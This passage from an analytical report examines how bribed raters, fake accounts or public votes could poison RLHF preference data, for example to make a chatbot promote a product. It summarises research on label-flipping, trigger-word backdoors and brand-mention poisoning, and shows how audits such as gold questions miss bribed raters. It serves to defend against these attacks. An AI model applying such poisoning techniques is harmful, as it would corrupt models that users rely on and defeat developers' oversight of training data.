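The reward models in this experiment provide a rough check on the arithmetic. Every altered label turned a win for the shorter answer into a win for the longer one, so altering 5% of the labels added five percentage points to the longer answers' share of wins. On test comparisons, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher 41.5% of the time. The random attack raised this to 46.1%, close to the expected five-point increase, and the selective attack raised it to 50.2%.

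Neither attack much changed the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer, the figure a developer would normally watch. Accuracy was 69.9% before the attacks and at least 69% after each.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that resembles what a company might do to make a chatbot promote it. The attacker tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or Shell, in a chosen tone. The researchers added poisoned comparisons to two public datasets. The additions came to 1% of a set of 349,000 comparisons built from Reddit votes and 4.6% of a set of 44,000 comparisons from Anthropic.

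The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept rising and reached at least 10% of test prompts. Of 24 attempts, 18 met that standard.

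Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at favourable mentions, the final model praised the target in answer to at least 95% of test prompts, including prompts unrelated to it. In five attempts at unfavourable mentions, the share of answers criticising the target never exceeded 3%. The reward models' accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72%.

These attackers could do more than a bribed rater can. They inserted new answers, written by another AI model to mention the target, and used some of them in an earlier stage of training, where a model learns by imitation. A rater who only compares answers can reward a mention of the product but can't add one. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. The product in the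 worked example should easily exceed that rate on its own topic, since it appears in half of the answers that raters compare there.

Broad changes to a model's character seem to require far more compromised ratings. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make three 7-billion-parameter models harmful across many subjects by swapping labels without changing the prompts. Swapping 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as swapping 50% at random. Swapping half the labels at random leaves only noise, because each recorded choice then has an even chance of being reversed. Few outsiders could corrupt such a large share of a dataset.

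### Secret triggers

The smallest figures in this literature, such as 0.5%, come from attacks that put a secret word or phrase in the prompt. The model behaves normally until somebody types the phrase. Security researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a malicious rater who both writes prompts and judges the answers. The rater ends harmful requests with a secret word and then prefers the more harmful answer. They simulated this attack on about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

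A clean 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher 73% of the time, with or without the secret word. Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 of them, lowered that rate to 43% when the word was present. Without the word, the rate was 74.5%, slightly higher than before.

The dilution formula accounts for attacks that use a secret word. No honest rater writes prompts containing the word, so ε, the compromised share of ratings, is 100% among prompts that do. With no honest ratings to outweigh, the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

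The backdoor appeared in the final chatbot only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that broke the reward model. Poisoning 3% was enough if they trained for twice as long or limited the attack to one subject, murder, but the murder-only attack spread little to other kinds of harm. They suspect that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest raters already disagree so much. They say that poisoning 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

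Pathmanathan and colleagues later reported that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant such a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, a tenth of the share reported for RLHF. The result depends heavily on which comparisons the attacker poisons, so it doesn't by itself show that DPO is ten times as fragile. The table shows how harmful GPT-4 rated a Llama 2 model's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, after five passes through the data.

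| Share poisoned | Comparisons taken at random | Comparisons chosen for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the attacker chose comparisons at random, corrupting 0.5% of the data had no more effect than corrupting 0.1%, and the attack began to work at around 4%, much as it had with RLHF. To choose influential comparisons, the attacker first had to train a clean model on the entire dataset. The choice also transferred poorly between models. Of the three models, Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their most influential comparisons, and Llama 2 shared almost none with them. A briber who knows neither the full dataset nor the model can't pick out the influential comparisons, so the 0.5% figure overstates the danger from bribed raters.

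The effect of poisoning a given share of the data also varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of a dataset to make 21 open models mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration after a trigger phrase. Averaged over the four targets, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 resisted far better than the 7-billion-parameter version, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did far worse than the 7-billion one.

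Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoned share, $s$, and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla and the model Llama-3-8b, their fit is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,s - 7.41$$

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by about four. The formula gives 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. For this target, small amounts of poisoned data seem to have very little effect, and mentions seem to rise steeply only above a share of about 3%, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount can change a model dramatically.

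The line describes the paper's data but is not a general law. It exceeds 100%, an impossible value, at a compromised share of about 5.2%. At a share of 3%, it predicts Tesla mentions in about 6% of Qwen-1.5-14b's answers, whereas the paper's main experiment recorded a rise of 65 percentage points.

A secret trigger is of little use to the accounting company, because shop owners would never type it. But an ordinary feature of the prompt can also be a trigger. Wang and colleagues used questions that begin with "How". Their poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions and 54% of the rest. A subject such as accounting software could probably work the same way, though honest raters would also be rating answers on that subject, so the tipping point would apply again.

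### The fewest ratings that could work

Experiments show that particular attacks succeed, but they can't rule out a cheaper one. Several theorists have looked for the minimum.

In Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker can only swap labels in an existing dataset, and the developer trains a simplified model with DPO. Each comparison pulls the model in some direction, and training settles where the pulls cancel out. Suppose the attacker wants it to settle somewhere else. At that point the honest data would pull it back with a total strength $G$. Swapping one label changes the total pull by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is DPO's version of the drift penalty $\tau$. The number of swaps must therefore be at least

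$$\frac{G}{2\beta}$$

Meeting this bound is necessary for an attack to succeed but not sufficient, because the available comparisons may not combine to move the model in the direction the attacker needs. Determining whether they can is computationally hard in general.

The same reasoning reproduces the tipping point. If the 6,000 ratings on the accounting product are treated as votes on a single pair of answers, and the starting model favours neither, a tie takes $6{,}000 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 600$ swapped labels. Compromising one sixth of the ratings, or 1,000, swaps that many, because 60% of them would honestly have gone to the rival.

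Kusaka and colleagues studied a malicious rater who likewise can change only the labels. They showed that this attacker can often produce the same reward model with fewer changes than an existing attack uses. The reduction is largest when the dataset is big and the reward model uses few features of each answer, because many different sets of labels then produce the same scores. Their attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which a rater normally can't.

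*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO when an attacker adds new comparisons. The further the attacker's goal is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO tends to resist the change compared with RLHF. This need not contradict the view that DPO is more fragile, because Nika and colleagues studied what it takes to impose a complete pattern of behaviour on a simplified model, while Pathmanathan and colleagues measured one kind of harm in real models. An outsider who wants a different answer about accounting software is seeking a small departure from the starting model, so DPO's resistance to large ones would probably do little to prevent it.

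Yang and colleagues conclude more simply from the 2025 analysis that the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. Doubling the honest data therefore doubles the number of comparisons an attacker must add, as the dilution formula also predicts. These results all assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Nika and colleagues assume full knowledge of the setting, and an attacker can't calculate $G$ without the honest data. The minimum therefore applies to a perfectly informed attacker, and real bribers should expect to pay for more comparisons.

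### Votes from the public

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by the votes of visitors who compare two answers. An outsider can influence the ranking by adding votes, without persuading existing voters. If a majority share $p$ of $N$ honest votes favours one model, then $N(2p-1)$ extra votes for its opponent produce a tie. With 10,000 honest votes split 52–48, 400 extra votes are enough.

Real leaderboards combine many such contests, so the number of votes needed to change a ranking also depends on how far apart the neighbouring models are. In the simulation of leaderboard manipulation mentioned earlier, about a thousand votes changed a ranking, which is of the same order. A false ranking misleads customers immediately, but it affects a model's behaviour only if a developer trains on the votes or uses the ranking to decide what to train.

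User feedback, such as the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply, is similarly vulnerable. Rando and Tramèr warn that attacks could become harder to detect if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users. If 6,000 honest users rated the accounting answers and favoured the rival 60–40, the company could force a tie with 1,200 ratings from accounts it controlled. It could also write the questions, so all 1,200 ratings would be about the right topic.

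Some existing training data began as public votes. The larger dataset in *Best-of-Venom* came from Reddit users who voted answers up or down, not intending to train a chatbot. Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted ready-made comparisons into this dataset but didn't test whether rigging the votes would have had the same effect.

### Biased models with honest raters

A model can end up promoting a product even when ε is zero. *Alignment Tampering*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines what happens when the answers that raters compare are biased. These answers usually come from the model in training. If its biased answers are also better written, raters will pick them for the writing, and the preference data doesn't record the reason.

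Suppose raters choose the better-written answer 80% of the time and have no opinion about accounting software. If the answer that recommends a particular accounting product is the better-written one in 70% of comparisons, it will win $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of the time. A reward model trained on those choices could easily learn to score answers higher for recommending the product.

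*Alignment Tampering* found in experiments that training increased several kinds of bias, including favourite keywords, brand promotion and sexist propaganda. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust did not fully remove these biases without lowering the quality of the answers.

If a chatbot begins to favour one company, investigators who suspect a bribe have reason to examine the ratings. But honest raters could have produced the same bias if the better answers they were shown tended to recommend that company's products. Replacing the raters wouldn't help in that case, because the new ones would see the same pairs of answers. The developer would need comparisons between answers of equal quality that recommend different products.

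### From small models to commercial ones

None of the poisoning experiments described here used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and many of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Rando and Tramèr, and separately Fu and colleagues, found that larger models were not consistently safer within the range they tested. This is a reason not to assume that today's much larger systems are immune, but it doesn't show that they are equally vulnerable. Results varied so widely between models in *PoisonBench* that a percentage measured on one model is a poor forecast for another.

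The experiments also leave out defences that a commercial project may have. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels, that one person writes the prompt and rates the answers, and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages of training. They note that giving the writing and rating to different people would make it harder to pair a secret word with a dishonest choice. They also had to rely on answers that other models had written years earlier, so an attack on a project that keeps collecting fresh ratings might turn out differently.

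Commercial developers may also combine ratings from several vendors with other kinds of training data, and how much this helps depends on the subject of the extra data. In the specialist pool, 1,500 of the 6,000 ratings on the product were compromised. If a second vendor supplied another 6,000 honest ratings on the same comparisons, ε would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and the rival would win again with 52.5%. A million extra ratings on poetry would cut the compromised share of the whole dataset to about 0.1%, but the share for accounting software would still be 25%.

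Ratings on one subject can influence a model's behaviour on another, so unrelated data may do some good, and a bribe may do some harm outside its target. The published results aren't enough to calculate how much. A developer who has the model and the ratings can measure the effect directly by training one copy with the suspect ratings and one without, then comparing the answers each gives to shop owners.

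## Setting contact rules and screening raters

Training a second copy of a model to measure the effect of suspect ratings is expensive, and a developer will do it only after somebody has noticed a problem. It is usually cheaper to make raters harder to reach, bribe or impersonate. Few companies publish their rules on contact with raters, and nobody appears to have tested whether such rules reduce bribery. The case for most of these measures therefore rests on reasoning and on past failures of similar measures.

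### Who may talk to raters

A contact rule specifies who may talk to raters about the work and which channel they must use. In the worked example, the developer could let the project lead and two vendor managers answer questions in one archived chat channel that every rater can read. New instructions would appear only there. A private message about which answer to prefer would then break the rule even if the project lead sent it, so raters wouldn't have to work out whether the sender was allowed to ask.

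Online marketplaces already have parts of such a rule. The closest is the *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where companies post small tasks for remote workers. It bars users from asking workers for an email address or phone number, trying to identify them, or contacting people unsolicited. Upwork, a general freelance marketplace, forbids clients and freelancers to exchange contact details before a contract starts but lets them talk elsewhere afterwards, when a rater would be worth bribing. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require contributors to use "the appropriate channel" for questions and concerns.

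The accounting company never agreed to the contact rules and will ignore them, but the rules still remove innocent explanations. Without them, a vendor manager who privately messages fifty raters about accounting software can claim to have been clarifying the guidelines. The rules make the message itself a breach, so nobody has to prove what the manager intended.

The rule takes staff time, and it fails if the official channel doesn't work. A communications expert Bianet calls Victoria, who rated answers for a leading AI laboratory, said all communication on her project ran through Slack. Team leads rarely replied to questions about broken tasks or changing guidelines, and some wrote "No DMs!" on their profiles. That is close to the recommended arrangement of one channel and no private messages, but raters who get no answer there will look for help elsewhere, and a friendly stranger with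 a stake in the ratings could easily provide it.

A contact rule also shouldn't stop raters from talking to journalists, lawyers or unions about their jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and argue that workers must be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements. A developer can allow these conversations by limiting the ban to messages about how to rate.

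### Reporting an approach

To win over fifty raters, the company will probably have to approach more than fifty. Suppose it approaches 100 and half refuse. If each of those who refuse has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, the chance that the developer hears about it is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

If each rater has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of exposing the scheme drops to 39%. A duty to report can therefore expose a large scheme even if most raters keep quiet, but it protects much less against an outsider who approaches a single manager.

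Raters may not report suspicious messages for fear of losing their jobs. Victoria's colleagues openly worried that one badly rated task or one missed update at midnight would get them dismissed. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites US media reports from 2025 that workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that helped improve Google's Gemini models, lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. A rater who had heard about this might well delete a suspicious message instead of reporting it, even though the GlobalLogic workers weren't reporting bribes.

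A developer that wants raters to report offers should promise to keep giving them work while it investigates, and to pay them for the time they spend reporting. Raters also need a way to report that bypasses the vendor, because the offer may have come from a vendor manager. Scale AI told the news agency AFP that it gives workers an anonymous support hotline. Investigators can't tell from an anonymous report whose ratings to check, but if the caller names the product, they know which comparisons to look at. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, particularly where raters compete for work, and a cash reward would attract more of these.

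### Declaring conflicts of interest

Some raters have a stake in the answers before anyone offers them money. Bianet describes a workforce that includes people with full-time jobs elsewhere, and one of them might work for the accounting company. The developer can ask raters about their employers, investments, close relatives and other rating work, then avoid assigning them comparisons that involve those interests. If 30 of the 1,000 raters declared an interest in accounting software, the other 970 would have to do only about 180 extra ratings of the product in total.

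The form is useful even though a dishonest rater will leave it blank, because a developer can check a false statement about an employer against records but can rarely prove why a rater preferred one answer over another. On such a form, the Mercor manager who enrolled his father and brother as contractors would have had to lie about them in writing.

Vendors can have conflicts of interest as well. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, which was supplying data to Meta's competitors. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, soon said it would cut ties. According to an article by Silva, published by the research organisation SOMO, Google reportedly wanted to keep Meta from seeing Google's priorities and data. That concern was about leaks rather than slanted ratings, but a part-owner with access to a rival's project might be able to slant the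 ratings too. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent.

### Identity checks

Checks at sign-up stop an outsider from creating fifty fake rater accounts. Vendors typically ask for an identity document, a phone number and tax details, and CrowdGen requires every account to represent one real person. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* prohibit buying, selling or sharing accounts, and contributors who break the guidelines can lose access to tasks or have their accounts disabled.

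AlgorithmWatch tested these checks. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident let Felix, a man with a Kenyan phone number, apply for an Outlier account in the reporter's assumed name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, a service that made him appear to be in a Spanish home, and a confirmation message arrived on the reporter's Spanish phone. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't find out whether it would have approved the account. A willing accomplice could have uploaded a genuine document. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day, but people in this trade aren't reliable witnesses. When the reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and delivered nothing. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the checks catch some false accounts.

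Repeated identity checks during the work are meant to catch accounts that change hands after approval. They fail if the owner returns to show their face and then lets someone else use the account again. Owners have a reason to help because they get a share of the pay. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that the Canadian owner of his account gave him half. Mercor's staff suspected that impostors had used stolen credentials to pass its checks. Identity checks also can't catch a vetted rater who takes a bribe, because that rater is the real account owner.

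Identity data is also dangerous to keep. Bianet reports that after the Mercor breach, workers filed several class actions in April 2026 over the exposure of recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. A vendor could reduce the danger by deleting identity documents soon after checking them, but it would then have less to compare a worker's face with in later checks.

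### Hiding the client, the model and the other raters

After a bug revealed the names of reviewers at ICLR, outsiders offered them bribes. Raters who don't know which company they work for are harder to find, since they can't mention it on a public profile. Hiding which model wrote each answer makes it harder for raters to favour a particular developer's model, which matters if the briber is a rival AI company. It doesn't stop the accounting company, because its product's name has to appear in the answer. Keeping raters from knowing one another makes it harder for one to recruit the rest.

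Such secrets can leak. Outlier doesn't name its clients, but AlgorithmWatch found documents indicating that they include Google and Meta. Clients may also learn who the raters are. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, lets the company share contributors' personal information with clients to show that it has confirmed the contributors' identities. A salesperson at the client might then be able to look up the raters. An anonymous certificate for each rater would give the client much the same assurance.

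Blinding also interferes with other protections. The open chat channel that suits a contact rule shows raters who their colleagues are, unless they use pseudonyms. Raters who don't know the client can't declare an interest in it, so the vendor has to ask about their interests in general and check for conflicts itself. Raters who can't talk to one another can't discuss a suspicious message or their pay. Secrecy also protects companies from scrutiny. Silva notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

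### Random assignment

Random assignment prevents an outsider from choosing who judges the product, and using several raters per comparison limits what one of them can do alone. If three raters judge each comparison and a share ε of the pool is compromised, the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$$

| Raters per comparison | Compromised majority at ε = 5% | Compromised majority at ε = 25% |
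|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 25% |
| Three | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| Five | 0.1% | 10.4% |

With three raters per comparison, the accounting company would control the majority in about 15 of the 2,000 comparisons on its product if the work goes to all raters, and in about 310 if it goes to the specialist pool.

The 0.7% figure overstates the protection, because one bribed rater can often change the majority without a second. When one of the three raters is bribed, the rival wins only if both honest raters choose it. The rival then wins 36% of the time, compared with 65% when all three raters are honest. At ε = 5%, about 13.5% of comparisons have exactly one bribed rater, and these account for roughly nine tenths of the majorities that the rival loses to bribery.

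Three ratings cost three times as much as one. Random assignment also sends tax questions to people who have never filed a business return, so a developer might prefer specialists even though there are fewer of them. Recruiting more specialists would help, as would limiting how many comparisons each rater can judge on a topic.

Assignment stops being random when raters can pick their tasks. On Victoria's project, raters kept refreshing the page and claimed new tasks within seconds. Declining tasks has a similar effect. If the bribed raters declined half of the tasks they opened but kept every one that mentioned the product, each would judge twelve product comparisons instead of six, ε would double to 10%, and the chance of a compromised majority would rise from 0.7% to 2.8%. A developer can count how often each rater declines, but it shouldn't forbid declining, because some tasks involve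 suicide or violence. Scale told AFP that workers can stop such tasks whenever they choose.

### When a bribe is tempting

Suppose a rater who takes a bribe keeps the money and loses the job if the developer finds out. Write $B$ for the bribe, $d$ for the chance of detection and $E$ for the earnings the rater still expects from the work. A purely self-interested rater is tempted when

$$B > d \times E$$

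A rater who earns $50 an hour for 20 hours a week, and expects 26 more weeks of work, stands to lose $26,000. If the chance of detection is 5%, any bribe above $1,300 is tempting, and that threshold falls to $200 when only four weeks of work remain.

| Weeks of work left | Earnings at risk | Tempting bribe at 5% detection | Tempting bribe at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $26,000 | $1,300 | $5,200 |
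| 6 | $6,000 | $300 | $1,200 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $200 | $800 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $50 | $200 |

The accounting company would pay about $65,000 to corrupt fifty raters with 26 weeks left on their contracts, but only $10,000 if they had four weeks left. Short contracts are therefore cheap to corrupt, and a data contract of the kind Lambert describes may run for only six weeks. The threat of dismissal is also weakest at the end of a contract, and an audit that finishes after a rater has left can't lead to dismissal.

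How much work raters expect matters more than what their contracts say. Victoria's hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Another rater told Bianet that a project he had worked on for two years ended with an email to the whole team. Developers cause some of this insecurity. Appen, a vendor, lost about 30% of its revenue when Google dropped it in 2024, according to Silva. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client would struggle to promise raters six months of work.

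Low pay has the same effect. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. With four weeks of work left and a 5% chance of detection, that worker's threshold is $87. A rater who could quickly find similar work elsewhere has even less to lose.

The condition leaves out honesty, which will lead many raters to refuse any bribe, and legal risk, which makes being caught worse. It also leaves out financial need. In the same survey, 86% of workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and $200 today may matter more to them than a small chance of losing several thousand dollars later. This isn't evidence that badly paid raters take more bribes, but it does mean that the threat of dismissal is a weak deterrent for them.

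Guaranteed hours and proper notice would raise $E$, though the developer would have to pay for work it might not need. Holding back part of the pay until an audit is complete would also raise $E$. A $2,000 completion bonus adds $100 to the threshold if the chance of detection is 5%. But a vendor that withheld wages already earned would put more pressure on people who are short of money.

### Paying for careful work

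*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies rater pay with a principal-agent model, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. The rater judges some share of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. Care takes effort, so the rater chooses that share based on the contract. The company sees only whether each of $n$ checked ratings passes a test.

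Checking a rater's choices against an expert's works badly on close calls. In the worked example, an honest rater and an honest expert would agree on 52% of the product comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected from a rater tossing a coin. For three real datasets with many close calls, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked ratings per rater to be reasonably reliable. Each rater in the worked example supplies only about 300 ratings in total. Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice instead, since a careful rater should nearly always repeat the same choice, while a guesser will repeat it half the time.

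The company can then pay a fixed bonus to raters who pass enough checks, or use a linear contract, in which pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. Either way it does worse than if it could observe effort directly, because raters dislike having their income depend on a noisy test and want compensation for the risk. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n} \ \text{(linear contract)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}} \ \text{(bonus)}$$

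where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much one check reveals about effort. Checking four times as many ratings eventually cuts the shortfall to a quarter with a linear contract, but only to a little under half with a bonus. These are mathematical results, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with simulations, and they haven't tested the contracts on working raters.

They conclude that better checks and better contracts reinforce each other. The same is true in the bribe condition because it multiplies $d$ by $E$. Doubling detection from 5% to 10% adds $1,300 to the threshold when the rater has 26 weeks of work left, but only $200 when four weeks are left.

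But Liu and colleagues model raters' effort and do not assume that raters have bad intentions. A bribed rater who always chooses the accounting product would pass every repeat check on it. Honest raters occasionally change their minds, so a contract that rewards consistency could pay the bribed rater slightly more than an honest one.

### Surveillance, pay and wrongful rejection

A vendor can also try to raise the chance of detection by watching people work. On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Noyb said in a statement that Outlier collects "huge amounts of personal data" and forces workers through invasive biometric checks.

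The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds (The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the data was detailed enough to reconstruct a video of a whole work session. Workers must also send identity documents and videos of their faces to a verification firm, Persona, which the complaints say repeats these checks without explanation, in breach of EU rules on biometric data. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data and, according to the complaints, none received an answer.

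Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said that it discloses its practices, workers consent to them, and it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It said a separate tool records the screen on certain projects, and contributors opt in and switch it on themselves. Outlier's terms from August 2026 provide for roughly one screenshot a minute on those projects and include a warning that the screenshots may show private messages, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Scale replied.

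Whatever regulators decide, this kind of monitoring is poorly suited to detecting bribery. Keystrokes may reveal pasted text or a different person at the keyboard, but a bribed rater clicks on an answer just as an honest one does. The monitoring may also help an outsider contact raters. noyb alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive workers' contact details, and a vendor that wants to keep strangers away from its raters should share those details with as few companies as possible.

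*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, reports that workers in five countries said Outlier mostly doesn't pay for training and meetings, and that one in the US put the real rate below $5 an hour. A British doctoral student told reporters from the same investigation that he had done 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months, according to taz's *Ausbeutung im Tech-Sektor*. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed local minimum wages, which could be consistent with the workers' accounts if Scale counts only paid hours. A DiPLab researcher, citing interviews with workers, said Outlier also offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even a rater who never slept would have about seven minutes per task, so the all-or-nothing bonus rewards haste.

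Stricter checks also reject more honest people. Suppose people other than the vetted raters operate 20 of a vendor's 1,000 accounts, and an identity check flags 90% of those accounts and 3% of the genuine ones. It will flag 18 impostors and about 29 honest raters. If the vendor immediately suspends every flagged account, most of the people who lose their work will have done nothing wrong. Under Remotasks' *Community Guidelines*, which cover another Scale platform, contributors get notice of changes to their accounts "when feasible", but the company may act immediately over violations or security risks. Having a person review each flagged account before suspending it would cost more but spare many of the honest raters.

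Wrongly rejecting honest raters also weakens the deterrent against bribery. If honest raters have a 3% chance of losing the job and bribed raters have a 5% chance, taking a bribe adds only two percentage points of risk. For a rater with 26 weeks of work left, the smallest tempting bribe falls from $1,300 to $520.

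## Auditing ratings for signs of outside influence

Contact rules and identity checks will miss some bribes, so a developer also needs ways to detect bribery from the ratings themselves. Most audit methods come from research on careless or unskilled online workers. A bribed rater may be careful and skilled, and some methods that are good at detecting guessing are almost useless for detecting bribery.

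### Gold questions

To write gold questions, the hidden test items with known answers, a developer first has to find comparisons that have a right answer.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of rater pay to derive two requirements for golden questions, the test items mixed into raters' work. The answer should be nearly certain, because a thoughtful choice on a 50–50 comparison looks the same as a guess. The question should also resemble the rest of the work, or raters will take care only when they recognise a test.

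The method starts with an existing reward model, which estimates the probability $\hat P$ that people would prefer answer A in each unrated comparison. The developer ranks the comparisons by $|\hat P - \tfrac12|$ and selects the highest-ranked ones, and human experts can then discard any that look doubtful. On most of the six public datasets tested, the reward model matched the recorded choice in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about.

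Liu and colleagues then tested the questions on 90 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers each time. Two of the nine were test items. For half the people, these were disguised gold questions. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both test items right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

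| Test items | Accuracy on other comparisons, raters who passed | Accuracy on other comparisons, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones more clearly, but the experiment was small, and the other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers.

A project needs many gold questions, and Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and a hundred. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice and flag gold questions when a small pool keeps repeating. If 1,000 raters each answer 15 gold questions from a pool of 30, about 500 raters see each gold question, while only three see each ordinary comparison. Raters could then identify the gold questions by asking which items their friends have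 seen.

Badly designed gold questions can be worse than none. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), researchers asked online workers to compare compressed videos with the originals. They retested 26 workers with a suspicious history, found a systematic pattern in their answers, and recommended ensuring that a file's metadata doesn't match the expected answer. Using redesigned questions, they rejected 38.8% of submissions. In the remaining submissions, participants passed a second, hidden set of gold questions 97.5% of the time.

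Redesigning the gold questions also changed the study's result. Light compression should be invisible, so its average score should be near zero. The average was −1.6 with no gold questions, −1.9 with the original ones and −0.1 with the new ones, so the original questions seem to have kept the wrong raters.

### Why a bribed rater passes

Suppose 15 of a rater's 300 comparisons are gold questions and the pass mark is 12. A careful rater who gets 92% of gold questions right has a 97% chance of passing, while someone tossing a coin has a 2% chance. The fifty raters bribed by the accounting company will do about as well as the careful rater, because they judge everything except the company's product honestly. The product appears in 2% of the project's comparisons, so there is a 74% chance that none of a rater's 15 gold questions mentions it.

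Selecting gold questions by certainty makes this blind spot larger. Honest raters split 60–40 on the product, so a good reward model would give those comparisons a probability of about 0.6, only 0.1 from an even split, and the selection method would skip them. If the developer trained that reward model on bribed ratings, some of its confident answers could also be wrong.

Auditors can write gold questions about the product, such as one in which the answer recommending it falsely claims that it can file a particular tax return. A rater who always chooses the product would fail, but one instructed to favour it only when the two answers are close would pass. A developer also can't write such questions for every product that somebody might pay to promote.

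General gold questions are best at catching raters who guess, raters who deliberately reverse their answers, and people who bought an account but lack the skill for the job. These questions are probably poor at catching answers copied from a chatbot, because chatbots are most likely to get the clearest questions right.

### Repeated items

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposed showing raters some comparisons twice, which works only if careful raters answer consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that real raters are much less consistent than this requires.

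Raters in two public datasets, who gave scores from 0 to 100, often scored near-identical items differently. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The typical PRISM rater scored the two items at least 15 points apart in more than half of the near-identical pairs they saw, and the typical PluriHarms rater did so in about a third of similar pairs. People may be more consistent when choosing between two answers than when giving scores, but a rater's failure to repeat a judgment is weak evidence of bad faith.

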